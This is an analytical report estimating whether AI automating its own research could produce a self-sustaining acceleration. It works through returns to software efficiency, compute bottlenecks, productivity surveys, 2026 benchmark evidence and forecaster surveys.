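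Their range for *r* of roughly 1 to 4 comes from fields in which the stock of computers was growing, so researchers could find easy gains at each new scale. To allow for fixed hardware, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, which straddles the threshold, but they still call self-sustaining progress "at least decently likely". They chose the size of this reduction by judgement rather than calculation. Gundlach and colleagues later found that most efficiency gains in language models appear only at large scale, which suggests that the reduction could well be larger.

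Training time could also slow progress, since a leading model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can finish its next run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Using the gains this way would slow the acceleration at first but not necessarily prevent it.

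### The compute bottleneck

The more serious objection is that AI researchers would run out of computing power for experiments. Epoch AI pointed out that labour and capital in American manufacturing have an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7. If the two inputs are equally important, the standard formula with that elasticity limits the speed-up from unlimited labour to about sixfold.

Davidson replied to this for Forethought with many arguments. Economists estimate the elasticity of substitution from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but AI labour might grow a millionfold. Their data show the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. Long-run estimates are also higher, because firms find new ways of working when one input becomes abundant. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in weeks. Davidson thinks an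 elasticity between 0.83 and 1 is most likely, partly because he finds a cap below tenfold implausible.

His cap depends on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally. At the leading companies, computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending, and using that as its weight lowers the caps a great deal:

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest speed-up, equal weights | Largest speed-up, computing at two thirds |
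|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 5.7× | 2.8× |
| 0.83 | 32× | 7.6× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× | 58× |

Davidson's strongest argument is that research needs experiments, and each doubling of efficiency lets a fixed supply of chips run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments the world can run near the size of the largest models has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress didn't slow. That is decent evidence against the objection that only experiments of that size count, though the number of researchers rose over the same period and could have hidden the effect of the decline.

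Davidson puts the chance of a software-only explosion, in which effective compute grows 100,000-fold in under a year on fixed hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent. If effective compute normally grows about 13-fold a year, that is over four years of progress. In a later report for Forethought, he and Tom Houlden gave about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20 per cent chance that they would compress more than ten. The two sets of figures agree quite well, which is to be expected because Davidson helped produce both.

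### How strong is the loop now?

Eth and Davidson's threshold applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues wrote a condition that also covers partial automation. Better AI raises research effort, effort raises efficiency, and efficiency improves the AI. The loop sustains itself if

*r* × (gain in effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and efficiency is measured in natural-log units, each a factor of 2.72. The calculation sets *r* at 1 and uses 6.5 points per unit, based on the relationship between models' training compute and their scores, so doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points. Each one-point improvement must then make research at least 15 per cent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so that upgrade alone would have had to raise research productivity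 by at least 15 per cent.

For a rough estimate of the real gain, they start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming assistant Claude Code. Studies at that time had not established that AI made engineers faster at all, and one found that it slowed experienced programmers down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In between, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that the company's models made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points,

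ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087

or about 9 per cent per point. The strength of the loop is 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. Each push to research effort comes back as a further push about half as large, which in the long run would more than double the effect of the first one without sustaining itself. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold.

Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. It comes from people's own impressions, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4- to twofold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an assessment of an Anthropic risk report, refers to earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that the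 models help progress about as much as making every employee work 1.55 times as fast. Its author believes informed Anthropic staff would give a figure closer to 1.5 than 4.

Making staff faster also raises research effort by less than the same factor, because computing is part of effort too. With labour at a third of effort, the estimates fall further:

| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Loop strength if effort rises by the full amount | Loop strength if labour is a third of effort |
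|---|---|---|
| 4× | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1.55× | 0.18 | 0.06 |

A second calculation gives a similar answer. Cunningham and colleagues derive from older Epoch AI work that one index point is worth as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of a model. Multiplying that percentage by AI labour's share of research spending gives the gain in effort. At 35 per cent, the loop sustains itself only if AI labour accounts for more than half of research spending, and at 16 per cent it would fall just short even if AI labour accounted for all of it. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, and the figures behind the 16 to 35 per cent range come from 2023.

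The conclusion could be wrong for two reasons. First, *r* could be 2.1, the value implied by the highest estimate of efficiency growth. The threshold would then drop to 7 per cent per point, below the survey's 9 per cent. Second, the 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the recent gain could be larger. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise over time, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If productivity didn't change over the first 8 points and then rose fourfold over the last 8, the recent gain would be about 17 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. With the 1.55-fold estimate, it would be about 5 per cent, well below the threshold.

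The loop was probably too weak to sustain itself in mid-2026. How quickly it is getting stronger is much less certain but matters more for a forecast.

### Measures of automated research in 2026

Most of the evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score 15 months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite two of Anthropic's internal figures. The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

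An eightfold rise in code doesn't mean an eightfold rise in research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8), or about 1.8, times as fast, which is close to the lower estimates of productivity.

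Measuring the pace of progress avoids relying on self-reported productivity. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Mythos Preview, claims that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months, which would be three times the usual pace. But one strong release can produce such a figure by chance. METR estimates, from about a year of data, that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before. This estimate is consistent with a lasting doubling of the pace but too uncertain to establish one.

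Even 1.9 is hard to reconcile with the productivity figures. If labour is a third of effort, a fourfold gain in productivity raises effort by a factor of 1.6. If software accounts for half of all progress and speeds up in proportion to effort, total progress becomes only 1.3 times as fast. Either labour matters more than its share of spending suggests, or much of Anthropic's acceleration has other causes, such as extra computing power or catching up with competitors.

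Researchers who have reviewed this evidence want better data. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that the existing evidence can't support forecasts of automated AI research and depends on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect automation in real work and proposes tracking other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. That share would rise if a company replaced staff with AI, but it would also rise if the company bought more chips.

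METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about acceleration in a 2025 pilot survey, before most of this evidence existed. Eight people with experience in AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as much as it had in the six years from 2018. The median was 20 per cent for the experts and 8 per cent for the superforecasters. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, such an acceleration would require it to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

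METR also asked both groups how their forecasts would change if AI systems beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5 per cent. Success on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would have been weak evidence to them because many already expected it by 2027. The medians deserve little weight, since so few people took part and some seem to have understood the question differently. The more useful result is that success on a month-long research project would do more to persuade sceptics than success on another benchmark.

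### Could a pause serve as an experiment?

AI companies paused some of their training during 2026, which gave forecasters a sudden change in one input, something they normally lack. But a short pause has almost no visible effect on the usual scales. If the time horizon doubles every four months, losing two weeks of progress leaves it about 8 per cent lower than it would otherwise be. METR's confidence intervals for the best models are far too wide to show a difference that small.

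Research can also continue while training is paused. Staff can analyse old results and plan new experiments, and the company may use the idle chips for something else. If the company catches up quickly once training resumes, an outsider can't tell whether training compute mattered little or whether the staff had built up several weeks of ideas.

A pause could still show how much AI labour contributes to research if a company stopped using AI agents for research while its people kept their usual computing resources. Suppose its researchers normally raise training efficiency by 8 per cent a month, but by only 5 per cent without AI. The company could then estimate, without a survey, that AI labour multiplies the rate of improvement by 1.6. It would have to log its improvements before, during and after the pause, and the pause would have to last long enough for people to finish projects begun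 with AI help. No company seems to have published such a comparison, so the pauses of 2026 have not yet given forecasters a usable estimate.
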